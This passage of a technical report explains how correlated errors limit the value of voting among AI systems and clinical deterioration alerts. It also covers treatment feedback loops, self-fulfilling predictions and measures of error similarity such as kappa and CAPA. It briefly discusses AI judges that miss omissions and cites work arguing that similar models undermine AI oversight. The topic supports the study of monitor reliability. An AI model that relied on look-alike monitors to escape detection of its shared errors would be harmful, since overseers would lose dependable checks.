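W is the part of the score that all the systems share, and ε is the part specific to one system. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A system is right when its score falls below a cutoff, so a high W makes the case harder for all of them. The ρ in this formula is the latent correlation, the correlation between two systems' unobserved scores.

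If Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, a system that is right with probability p has its cutoff at Φ⁻¹(p). In a very large panel, about half the systems have a positive ε and half a negative one, so the majority is wrong when √ρ W alone exceeds the cutoff. The probability of this is the panel's error floor:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

If each system is right with probability p = 0.8, the standard normal cutoff is 0.84. With a latent correlation of 0.6, dividing the cutoff by √0.6 gives 1.09, which a standard normal variable exceeds about 13.9% of the time. A majority vote among an unlimited number of such systems would therefore err about 13.9% of the time, compared with 20% for one system, a reduction of less than a third.

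A latent correlation is on a different scale from the error correlation calculated from 0s and 1s. If two alerts each miss 20 of 100 patients, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.37, so the alerts share about 10 of their 20 misses.

The floor also depends on the assumption that a single bell-shaped factor causes all the sharing. The table compares several ways in which alerts that each miss 20 of the 100 patients could share their misses. The two patterns with easy and hard patients were used earlier to show how differences in difficulty create correlation.

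| How the misses fall | Error correlation | Majority of three misses | All three miss | Majority of a very large panel misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 10.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Each alert misses 35% of 50 hard patients and 5% of 50 easy ones | 0.14 | 14.5 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Each alert misses 62% of 25 hard patients and 6% of 75 easy ones | 0.37 | 17.7 | 6.0 | 25 |
| Latent correlation of 0.6 | 0.37 | 17.0 | 6.4 | 13.9 |
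| Every alert misses the same 10 patients, and the other misses are independent | 0.44 | 13.1 | 10.1 | 10 |

Among the four correlated three-alert votes, the one with the highest error correlation misses the fewest patients, but it also has the most patients for whom none of the three alerts fires. So a hospital that knows only the error correlation between pairs of alerts cannot tell how well their vote will work.

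A large panel's result depends on how many patients most of the alerts get right. If each alert misses 35% of the hard patients, most alerts catch any given hard patient, and a majority vote of a large enough panel will catch them all. If each misses 62%, the vote of a large enough panel will miss all 25, which is worse than the 20 that a single alert misses. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove a version of this for repeated answers from one language model, where voting settles on the answer the model gives most often. For questions with two possible answers, they also show that voting with unlimited samples can change accuracy by at most 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ), where p is the model's average accuracy and ρ is the error correlation between two samples. With p at 0.8 and ρ at 0.9, that is 3.2 percentage points.

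Correlated errors don't always make a vote less accurate. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives an example with three advisers who are each right 70% of the time. All three are right in 50% of cases, exactly two are right in 30%, and none is right in 20%. Their error correlation is about 0.52, yet the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for independent advisers. The majority does better because there are no cases where only one adviser is right and the other two outvote it. The example is contrived, and there is no reason to expect errors in real alerts to follow this pattern.

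### Correlations among 28 language models

Li and Hai measured latent correlations in votes by 28 language models, 20 with downloadable weights and eight commercial ones, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models approved or rejected items whose correct answers were known: claims checked against a piece of evidence, solutions to school maths problems, short computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model voted four times on each of 1,557 items, for a total of 174,384 votes.

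Among the downloadable models, pairs from different families had an average latent correlation of 0.58 on items they should have approved and 0.60 on items they should have rejected. The middle 90% of estimates ran from about 0.24 to 0.85. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the error floor is 4.3% at a correlation of 0.24 and 18.1% at 0.85. The fact that two models come from different families is therefore a poor guide to how much a vote between them would help.

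After controlling for ability and task type, Li and Hai found that models from the same family did not clearly share more errors than models from different families. Bugaud found a clear family effect in models that answer questions about images, so the effect may depend on the models or the task. Asking one model several times barely helped, as its repeated votes had a median latent correlation of 1.00 and a majority of three reduced the average loss by only 0.001.

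Li and Hai compared majority votes from panels of three and 25 voters, scoring each panel by a loss that adds up its two kinds of error. With 25 voters, the loss fell modestly on fact checking, from 0.245 to 0.194, but rose on the maths solutions, from 0.895 to 0.921. The rise may be because many of the smaller models were close to guessing on maths. Under Condorcet's theorem, adding voters makes a majority less accurate when voters are wrong more often than right.

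These averages leave out models that approved or rejected nearly everything, because such votes contain too little information to estimate a latent correlation. The remaining pairwise correlations were estimated separately and could contradict one another, so Li and Hai had to adjust 77% of their correlation tables to make them mathematically possible. The value of about 0.6 is best read as a rough figure for these models on these tasks. The study did not test deterioration alerts, so the figure is not an estimate for them.

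### When to act on a minority of alarms

So far the hospital has acted only when two of the three alerts sound. It could also act on any single alert or wait for all three. The best rule depends on false alarms, which the example has not included. Suppose that each alert also sounds for 10% of the 900 patients who would not deteriorate, and that these false alarms are independent.

| The hospital acts when | Patients missed if misses are independent | Patients missed if every alert misses the same 10 | False alarms |
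|---|---|---|---|
| Any alert sounds | 0.8 | 10.1 | 244 |
| Two alerts sound | 10.4 | 13.1 | 25 |
| All three sound | 48.8 | 36.8 | 1 |

Acting on any single alarm, instead of waiting for two, produces 219 more false alarms. If the misses are independent, it also catches 9.6 more patients, or one for every 23 extra false alarms. If the alerts share ten misses, but each performs exactly as before, it catches only 3.0 more, or one for every 74. A hospital willing to accept 50 false alarms to catch one more patient should therefore act on any alarm if the misses are independent, but wait for a second if the alerts share those ten misses.

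Li and Hai analyse this choice for panels of any size. In their version, a panel accepts or rejects proposals, some good and some bad, and the loss from a rule is

(share of good proposals rejected) + κ × (share of bad proposals accepted)

The weight κ is the odds that a proposal is bad, multiplied by the ratio of the harm from accepting a bad proposal to the harm from rejecting a good one. As κ rises, the best rule provably never becomes more lenient, whatever the correlations are. For the hospital, accepting a proposal means acting on alarms, and a bad proposal is a patient who does not need help. If false alarms become more harmful, the hospital should require at least as many alarms as before.

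Correlated errors make both extreme rules less useful. Requiring unanimity filters out fewer bad proposals when two systems tend to approve the same ones, and letting a single approval decide rescues fewer good proposals when they tend to reject the same ones. These two kinds of correlation can differ. In the hospital example, the alerts share misses but not false alarms, and a single correlation calculated across all patients would hide that difference.

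To test whether measuring correlation leads to better rules, Li and Hai used half of their items to estimate error rates and correlations and choose a rule for each panel, then scored that rule on the other half. They repeated this for five values of κ between 0.25 and 4. Simple majority voting had a loss of 60.25 (multiplied by 100). Choosing the number of votes required to suit the costs, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50. Also accounting for the correlations reduced it to 50.77.

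About four-fifths of the improvement came from considering how harmful each kind of mistake is. Accounting for correlation added less, 1.73 points with an interval of 0.68 to 2.33, although it changed the chosen rule in 41% of cases. A hospital that has never decided how many false alarms it would accept to avoid missing one patient should probably start there. It would also find the correlations harder to estimate, because Li and Hai knew the right answer to every item.

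### What unanimity is worth

A doctor looking at one patient doesn't know whether the majority is right, only how the votes fell. Condorcet worked out what she could conclude if the votes were independent and each voter was equally good at recognising both answers. List (2002), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, generalises his formula. If r is the probability of a condition before any tests, and positive results outnumber negative ones by m, the probability after the tests is

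r pᵐ / [r pᵐ + (1 − r)(1 − p)ᵐ]

The formula uses the margin of the vote, not the total number of tests. A vote of 507 to 493 is stronger evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 rather than 12.

That conclusion is hard to believe, and the reason is the independence assumption. If 1,000 tests were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, about 800 would agree with the truth, and a result of 507 to 493 would practically never happen. A doctor who saw one should doubt the tests, not count the margin. (List also shows that the rule fails when tests are better at detecting a condition than at ruling it out, or the reverse.)

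Very strong agreement can also be a warning. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) analyses police line-ups, in which a witness picks the culprit from a row of people. In its model, witnesses normally pick a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But in 1% of line-ups the procedure is flawed. For example, the suspect might be the only person who fits the description. Each witness then has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, whether or not he is guilty.

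If the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the line-up, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to its peak of about 94%. It falls with each further witness who agrees, and is below 60% after ten. Honest witnesses make enough mistakes that ten would rarely all pick the suspect, even if he were guilty, so a faulty line-up becomes the more likely explanation. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is faulty, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

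In this model, unanimity gradually becomes worthless as evidence of guilt, though it never becomes evidence of innocence. The probability of guilt drifts back to the 50% it started from. Gunn and colleagues compare this with a Talmudic rule under which a court acquitted a defendant if all its judges had voted to condemn. They recommend that people who make high-stakes decisions set an upper limit on agreement as well as a lower one. Their numbers depend on the assumption that a faulty procedure carries no information. If it carries even a little, enough witnesses will eventually push the probability back up.

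The same effect appears in the three-alert hospital with far fewer votes, because its shared failures are much more common than 1%. If the alerts missed patients independently, about 0.1% of patients who trigger no alert would deteriorate, compared with 4.2% of those who trigger one. If every alert misses the same ten patients, those who trigger no alert are slightly more likely to deteriorate than those who trigger one (1.5% versus 1.3%).

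A lone alert is some evidence that the patient is ill, but it also rules out her being one of the ten ill patients whom every alert misses. The second effect is a little stronger in this example, so she is slightly less likely to be ill than if no alert had sounded. Li and Hai find the same reversal in a panel of nine whose members share wrong approvals more than right ones. Approval by all nine can be weaker evidence than approval by eight.

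An upper limit on agreement would not help this hospital much. All three alerts are silent for about 666 of its 1,000 patients, and that silence is correct for about 656 of them. Staff can't treat silence as suspicious when it is the normal result, and the votes don't distinguish the ten patients the alerts missed from the other 656.

### What dissent is worth

Disagreement can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a good panel look unreliable. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often independent advisers would split, with at least two votes on each side. If 20 such advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the panel splits in about 61% of cases.

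As a panel grows, the probability of a split and the probability of a correct majority both approach 1. Which rises faster depends on the advisers' accuracy, p. With K advisers, the chance that all of them are right shrinks like pᴷ, and near-unanimity disappears at about that rate. The chance that the majority is wrong shrinks like [4p(1 − p)]^(K/2). These rates are equal when p² = 4p(1 − p), which gives p = 0.8. Splits eventually become more common than correct majorities if accuracy is below 0.8, but never do if it is 0.8 or higher. The change takes 14 advisers at an accuracy of 0.7 and 6 at 0.6.

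A split is still informative about the case at hand. The majority of fourteen independent advisers, each with an accuracy of 0.7, is correct 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. If the advisers are independent, a doctor is right to trust a narrow vote less than a lopsided one.

Sasahara and colleagues also simulated correlated panels of 14 advisers. When the advisers were independent, 95% of votes were split. That fell to 82.5% at a latent correlation of 0.2 and to 63% at 0.5. The rate at which all 14 advisers were wrong rose from one in 20 million with independent advisers to about one in 2,000 and one in 66 at those correlations. People using a correlated panel would therefore see fewer split votes, and more of the unanimous votes would be wrong.

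Low disagreement is not a reliable sign of shared errors. Easy cases also produce agreement, and some panels with correlated errors split evenly more often than independent panels do. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, four advisers are all right in 50% of cases, split two against two in 40%, and are all wrong in 10%. Their error correlation is about 0.37, yet independent advisers of the same accuracy would split two against two in only 26% of cases.

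## How delay and treatment hide a shared error after deployment

The example hospital cannot use the votes alone to identify the ten patients whom all three alerts miss each month. It could use outcomes, since a patient who collapses without any alert is an obvious miss. But some outcomes take months to become known, and by then staff have treated many of the patients, often because of the alerts. Vendors may also have retrained the alerts on outcomes changed by treatment.

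### Patients admitted before the first result

Suppose the hospital waits 90 days to settle each outcome so that it can include readmissions and deaths at home. In that time it admits 3,000 patients, and every alert misses the same 30 who will deteriorate. The hospital has admitted all 30 before it knows the first one's outcome.

One bad outcome doesn't reveal a pattern. If reviewers need ten such misses before they suspect a common cause, the tenth patient arrives at the end of the first month and her outcome is known 90 days later. By then the alerts have missed 40 patients. In general, the number of patients exposed is the number of cases reviewers need, plus the monthly rate of misses multiplied by the delay in months. Better analysis can reduce only the number of cases needed.

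Some delays are much longer. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes SPARRA, a score that estimates each Scottish resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. The health service issues new scores every month, so it issues about twelve more sets before the outcomes for one set are complete.

The software can also change during the wait. If a vendor updates its alert after two months, the first 90-day results describe a product the hospital no longer runs. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that updating the model underlying an AI judge creates a new judge, even if the product keeps its name.

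### Successes that look like false alarms

Treatment distorts the results even when they arrive quickly. Suppose staff treat every patient who triggers at least two alerts, and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations. The majority correctly flags about 87 of the 100 patients who would deteriorate without treatment. Treatment keeps about 43 of those 87 well, so their alerts look like false alarms.

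| Each month, with ten shared misses | If nobody were treated | After treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 86.9 | 43.5 |
| Flagged patients who stay well | 25.2 | 68.7 |
| Share of alarms that seem correct | 78% | 39% |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| Share of deteriorations that the vote seems to miss | 13% | 23% |
| Error correlation between two alerts | 0.44 | 0.57 |

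The panel looks much worse than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues call this a negative feedback loop, in which a model's success lowers its measured performance. The alerts that lead to the most effective treatments may have the lowest measured accuracy. A hospital that sees nearly 70 apparent false alarms a month may well decide to wait for all three alerts before acting. In the example, waiting would raise the number of missed patients from 13.1 to 36.8.

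In the last row of the table, treatment makes the alerts' errors look more alike. It removes from the count of deteriorations many of the patients most alerts caught, but none of those most alerts missed. Even fully independent alerts would then appear to have an error correlation of about 0.06.

So treating only flagged patients hides shared false alarms but not shared misses. The false alarms are hidden because the 25 patients who never needed help are mixed in with the 43 whom treatment saved. Misses disappear from the record when staff treat patients whom no alert flagged. If nurses spotted half of the ten patients whom every alert misses, and treated them with the same success, two or three of those misses would disappear.

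The distortion can also lead a hospital to buy the wrong alert. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) analyses a trial that assigns treatment at random. Measured accuracy is biased if an analyst calculates a model's AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy) separately for treated and untreated patients and averages the two. The bias depends partly on how closely the model's scores track the benefit of treatment. A model that gives its highest scores to the patients whom treatment helps most loses the most measured accuracy, because treatment prevents the events it predicted for them. In the paper's comparison, an inferior model can get the higher averaged AUC only if its scores track that benefit less closely than the better model's do.

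### Predictions that make themselves true

Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because a patient's prognosis is poor, for example when the treatment is scarce or burdensome. The bad outcome then makes the prediction look right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) works out when a model can harm patients in this way and still rank them accurately by risk.

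They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients then does worse than before. Their proof covers a deliberately simple setting:

- The model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, and neither group's outcome is certain.
- Doctors used to treat everybody or nobody, and now treat only patients whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold.
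- The mix of patients stays the same.

If doctors reserve treatment for patients with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment hurts neither group, the model is always self-fulfilling. The model is harmful if using it deprives a group of treatment that would benefit them. A model can easily be both self-fulfilling and harmful.

Their example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to spare some of them the side effects, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model gives people with fast-growing tumours low scores because they die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the people it would have helped.

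Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, 100 have fast-growing ones, and radiotherapy does nothing for the first group.

| Patients alive at six months | Slow-growing | Fast-growing | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours get it | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

For a yes-or-no predictor, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors it correctly predicted would survive and the share of deaths it correctly predicted. At first, both shares are 60 out of 100. After deployment, they are 60 of 80 survivors (75%) and 80 of 120 deaths (67%). The AUC therefore rises from 0.60 to about 0.71, even though 20 more people have died within six months.

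These numbers are not especially extreme, since van Amsterdam and colleagues also found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 in numerical experiments with moderate treatment effects. Good performance on historical data does not protect against harm, because the conditions for harm do not depend on that performance.

A check of the model's calibration (whether its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs) would detect a change. The model predicted that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, and only 20% did. But van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treat the same people as before, or the treatment has no effect on those for whom the decision changed. Any model that changes outcomes in this setting, even by saving lives, must therefore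 lose calibration.

The direction of the change in AUC isn't enough either. Its meaning depends on whom doctors now treat and whom they treated before:

| Patients treated under the model | Before the model | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those expected to do well | Everybody treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Those expected to do well | Nobody treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Those expected to do badly | Everybody treated | Benefit | Harm |
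| Those expected to do badly | Nobody treated | Harm | Benefit |

Deterioration alerts mostly belong in the last row, since they prompt extra care for patients at high risk. A falling AUC may mean that such an alert works, in which case a hospital would be wrong to withdraw it for poor performance. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table for judging past deployments, not as a substitute for a trial. Their setting also assumes that doctors previously treated everybody or nobody, which is rarely true of real records.

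A prediction can block learning even when it doesn't change the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw care from a patient who was predicted to die and would have died anyway, the prediction was right, but her death is not evidence for it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* raises the same concern about decisions to stop treatment as futile, because the patient's death after withdrawal then seems to prove that treatment was futile.

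### Retraining on altered outcomes

A vendor that retrains its alert on these records can turn a distorted measurement into a new error. For example, 60% of patients with a certain pattern of vital signs might deteriorate if untreated. The alert flags every patient whose predicted risk is above 40%, and treatment halves the risk, so only 30% of the patients in the new records deteriorate. The retrained alert scores the pattern at 30% and no longer flags patients who have it. Without treatment, 60% of them deteriorate, and the next retraining restores the warning. The alert alternates between working and failing, and each failure lasts until new outcomes are known and the vendor has retrained the alert.

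Errors that lead to withheld care don't correct themselves this way. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, and the hospital offers ECMO only at 10% or more. These patients go without it and die, so the retrained model predicts 0% survival. If ECMO later improves enough to save them, the records won't show it, because nobody in the group receives it.

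*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early attempt to measure such loops. Its simulation used 130,000 intensive care admissions from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury in the first five days of intensive care, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Vaid and colleagues varied how closely simulated doctors followed the predictions and how well the treatments worked, and altered the outcomes to match. They then tested three scenarios, with sensitivity fixed at 90%.

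| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model and retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so these losses mean more false alarms. The second and third scenarios matter most for a panel, because they show that using one model can degrade another, otherwise sound model. Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, and concluded that hospitals may have to record when staff use a prediction. Quoting a single figure from these wide ranges could mislead, since hospitals rarely know in advance how often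 doctors will follow a model or how well the treatment will work.

Scotland faced this problem with its SPARRA risk score. Family doctors had been able to see the third version for years when developers built the fourth from the records of about 5.8 million residents. If doctors had given extra care to people with high scores, some risk factors would look safer in the new training data than they were. Replacing the old score could then take that care away from people who still needed it. The developers proposed giving doctors the higher of the two scores, which slightly reduced accuracy and calibration. They did not measure how much the old score had altered the data, so the size of this credible hazard is unknown.

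This kind of contamination can create a shared error that no alert had at the start. If one alert prompts successful treatment for a certain kind of patient, every vendor that trains on the hospital's records, including the one that made the alert, can learn that such patients are safe.

Generative AI adds a more direct route, because models now write parts of the record. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write reports on 9,781 chest X-rays. They then trained each new generation from the same original model, using the same real images but only the previous generation's reports. Over four generations, the models left out more real findings but did not invent more, and false reassurance (reports of "no acute findings" when the image showed serious disease) rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

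He and colleagues also found that language models trained in this way grew more confident about their own text as they became much worse at predicting real clinical notes. A developer who tested them only on data like their training data would think they were improving. Two physicians who corrected discharge summaries from such a series had to change 57% of the content in the first generation and about 88% in the last two.

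The experiment is a worst case, since a real hospital's records would never consist entirely of AI text. Mixing in real data slowed the decline, but generating more synthetic data did not stop it. Some results also conflict. By one measure, the X-ray model's detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%, but by another it reported a collapsed lung in 95% of all images. The general mechanism is still plausible, because any company's model can learn to omit a finding if it is trained on charts that omit it.

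Developers can start a similar loop before any outcomes are known by using an AI judge to choose between versions of a product. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a system that writes consultation notes but omits the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. They cite research in which eight designs of AI judge could barely tell a complete note from one with a fact removed. A team that picks the highest-scoring version may therefore keep the omission or make it more common.

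### Disagreement as an early alarm

Before outcomes arrive, the panel's only warning of an error is disagreement among its three alerts. This works well when the alerts err independently, because at least one of the other two sounds for 19.2 of the 20 patients an alert misses. Staff can investigate the disagreement that day, regardless of how long the outcome takes or what treatment follows. When all three alerts share ten of those misses, another alert sounds for only 9.9 of the 20 patients.

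The hospital would hardly notice the loss of this warning. Most split votes come from false alarms among the 900 patients who would stay well. The alerts would split on a total of about 291 patients a month if their misses were independent, and about 270 if they shared ten misses. That total varies by about 14 in either direction by chance, and the hospital has no panel with independent misses to compare with its own.

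Language models can also share an error that their agreement hides. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined problems that a whole panel of models answered unanimously and wrongly, which no check based on agreement can flag. The researchers found six among 198 science problems, and four remained after they excluded doubtful cases. In each of the four, the models had relied on the same convention or assumption. On a chemistry problem, for instance, they all gave the enthalpy per mole. The rate was low, at about 2%, but these problems had known answers to check the votes against.

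Agreement is more informative when there are many ways to be wrong. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves that a wrong answer can get a large share of the votes only if the errors concentrate on it. If no wrong answer receives more than 1/L of the wrong votes, any answer with more than 1/L of all the votes must be correct. When wrong votes are split evenly between two answers, for example, any answer with a majority must be correct. Deterioration alerts have only one possible wrong answer, so L is 1 and no level of agreement guarantees correctness. Agreement could be more informative on a panel that chooses among many diagnoses, but on questions where the most popular answer was wrong, the study's median estimates of L were only 1.33 to 1.50.

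Mixing model families does not reliably restore disagreement as a warning of error. Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement, in which two models accept the same error, using two methods of reading the models' judgements. One method gave a rate of 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them, and the other gave 8.4% and 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models came from different families.

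When outcomes arrive, they can make a mistaken consensus look correct. Suppose the hospital adds a fourth alert, of a different kind, that catches the ten patients the others miss. Staff act on its warnings, and treatment prevents half of the deteriorations. In five of the ten charts, a reviewer now sees that only the new alert fired and that the patient stayed well. Its correct warning looks like a false alarm, and the other three alerts appear to have been right. More effective treatment makes the new alert look worse. A hospital that judged the new alert by these records might remove it, and a vendor that retrained it on them might cause it to miss such patients too.

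Withholding care can confirm a mistaken consensus even more completely. If three prognostic models wrongly agree that a patient cannot survive, doctors may decide against ECMO, and her death makes all three look correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* lists four conditions for a self-fulfilling prediction: people find it credible, they act on it, the outcome is sensitive to how they act, and the predicted outcome occurs. Agreement among several systems probably makes a prediction more credible, so a panel with shared errors may make a false prognosis more likely to come true. If one model had disagreed, the doctors would have had a reason to re-examine the case before deciding.

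### When these effects are small

Fast outcomes remove most of the harm from delay. The example has ten shared misses a month, or about one every three days, so the result of a six-hour forecast would usually be known before the next shared miss. Treatment can still hide the error, because staff can prevent shock within six hours, just as they can within 90 days.

Some predictions concern facts that treatment cannot change. Chen and colleagues use a dataset on urinary infections in which laboratories tested the bacteria for resistance to several antibiotics, including ones the patient never took. These results show whether a model predicted resistance correctly, whichever antibiotic the doctor prescribed. Biopsies can likewise show whether a model classified skin lesions correctly, provided that doctors also biopsy lesions the model labels as harmless.

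A weak treatment changes few outcomes. If treatment prevented 5% of deteriorations, only about four of the 87 correctly flagged patients would look like false alarms. The record would be nearly accurate, but the hospital would have little reason to run the alert.

Staff also limit the distortion when they often override the advice. If they acted on a random half of the panel's alarms, treatment would make about 22 correct warnings look like false alarms, instead of 43. Doctors often override AI advice, though not at random. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians written cases of complicated sepsis. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions. In 56.3% of decisions, they chose a treatment that experts had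 rated optimal, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the advice.

This is only partly reassuring. Physicians without advice chose the treatment the AI would have recommended in 8.0% of cases, so the advice more than tripled its use, and this effect was not clearly weaker when the advice was poor. Many who rejected the exact recommendation chose something close to it. Overrides help with evaluation only if the hospital records them. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that when staff follow an alert closely, its apparent poor performance may be a sign of success.

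A hospital can test whether its alerts are changing outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes a yes-or-no test that developers can repeat on new batches of cases. Other changes can look similar to the effects of alerts. ACP Internist notes that the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method for distinguishing shifts caused by the model from shifts caused by something outside it. A positive result from either method would show that the hospital's outcome records are distorted, but it would not identify the patients whom all of its alerts had missed.

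## Measuring error correlation and diversity when the right answers are known

Suppose that the hospital knew which 100 patients would deteriorate, as the designers of a test know the answers to its questions. It could then compare two alerts patient by patient. The usual measures of how alike their errors are all start from the same four counts. For two alerts that each miss 20 patients and share 10 of those misses, the counts are:

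| | Second alert catches her | Second alert misses her |
|---|---|---|
| First alert catches her | 70 | 10 |
| First alert misses her | 10 | 10 |

### Six measures from one table

The last column below gives the value each measure would have if the two alerts were independent and shared only 4 misses.

| Measure | Calculation | These alerts | Independent alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw disagreement | (10 + 10)/100 | 20% | 32% |
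| Joint miss rate | 10/100 | 10% | 4% |
| Phi coefficient | (70×10 − 10×10)/√(80×20×80×20) | 0.375 | 0 |
| Kappa | (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) | 0.375 | 0 |
| Agreement when both err | identical wrong answers/joint errors | 100% | 100% |
| Latent correlation | fitted to the four counts | 0.61 | 0 |

Raw disagreement, the share of patients for whom one alert is right and the other wrong, depends on the alerts' accuracy as well as on how much their errors overlap. Two alerts that each miss 10 patients, with none in common, disagree on 20 patients.

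The joint miss rate, the share of patients missed by both alerts, matters most to patients, but it does not distinguish alerts that make similar errors from alerts that are individually poor. Two independent alerts that each missed 32% of patients would also have a joint miss rate of about 10%.

Phi is the ordinary correlation between two columns of 0s and 1s, and is the error correlation used in the earlier examples. Kappa takes how often the alerts are both right or both wrong, here 80% of the time, and corrects for chance. Two independent alerts that are each right 80% of the time would match in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. The correction matters because accurate systems match often even when their errors are independent. Two independent systems match 82% of the time if each is right 90% of the time, but only 50% of the time if each is guessing between two answers. *Beyond accuracy*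 (2020) uses kappa in this way to compare image classifiers with people, and calls it "error consistency".

Phi and kappa are equal here only because the two alerts have the same miss rate. Suppose the second alert missed just 5 patients, all of whom the first alert also missed among its 20. Phi would then be 0.46 and kappa 0.35, the highest values possible with those miss rates, even though the first alert shared every one of the second's errors.

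The latent correlation would be 1 in that case, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. But it relies on the assumption that bell-shaped scores lie behind the errors, and a single pair of alerts can't test this, because some latent correlation will fit any two-by-two table. An empty cell also forces the estimate to 1 or −1, and with few patients, a cell can easily be empty by chance.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This measure leaves out how often both are wrong, and it is always 100% for alerts because each case has only one wrong answer. For systems that choose among several diagnoses, the agreement expected by chance depends on the number of options. If a question has k options, two models that pick wrong answers at random will match with probability 1/(k − 1).

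### From a correlation to a joint miss rate

If p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the error correlation (phi), the joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the joint miss rate expected by chance, and the second is the excess over that rate. For the two alerts, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.375 × 0.16 = 0.10.

The formula can produce impossible answers, because the two miss rates limit how large or small the correlation can be. The joint miss rate can't be higher than the better alert's miss rate, or lower than zero or p₁ + p₂ − 1, whichever is larger. With two miss rates of 20%, ρ can lie anywhere from −0.25 to 1. With rates of 20% and 5%, it must lie between −0.11 and 0.46. If a hospital took a correlation of 0.8 from a study of the first pair and applied it to the second, it would calculate a joint miss rate of 8%, even though the better alert misses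 only 5% of patients.

### Different wrong answers

When systems choose among several diagnoses, kappa counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that treats them as disagreement and also uses the probability each model gives to each option. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. Like kappa, it has the form

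(observed − expected)/(1 − expected)

To get the observed agreement on one question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. The observed term averages it over all questions. The expected term is

p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(k − 1)

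where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option. It assumes that independent models would spread the rest of their probability evenly over the k − 1 wrong options.

For example, suppose two models answer 100 four-option questions with full confidence and produce the same four counts as the two alerts. Kappa is 0.375 whichever wrong options they choose. CAPA is 0.42 if they always choose the same wrong option when both are wrong, and 0.13 if they never do. On yes-or-no questions answered with full confidence, CAPA equals kappa, so it gives no extra information for simple alerts.

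Because CAPA uses the models' probabilities, it can give two identical models the same score as independent ones. If both gave the correct answer a probability of 80% on every yes-or-no question, their CAPA would be 0, because answers drawn at random from those probabilities would match no more often than chance. But a hospital that acts on each model's most likely answer would get the same advice from both every time.

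Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, which agrees with the regression in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

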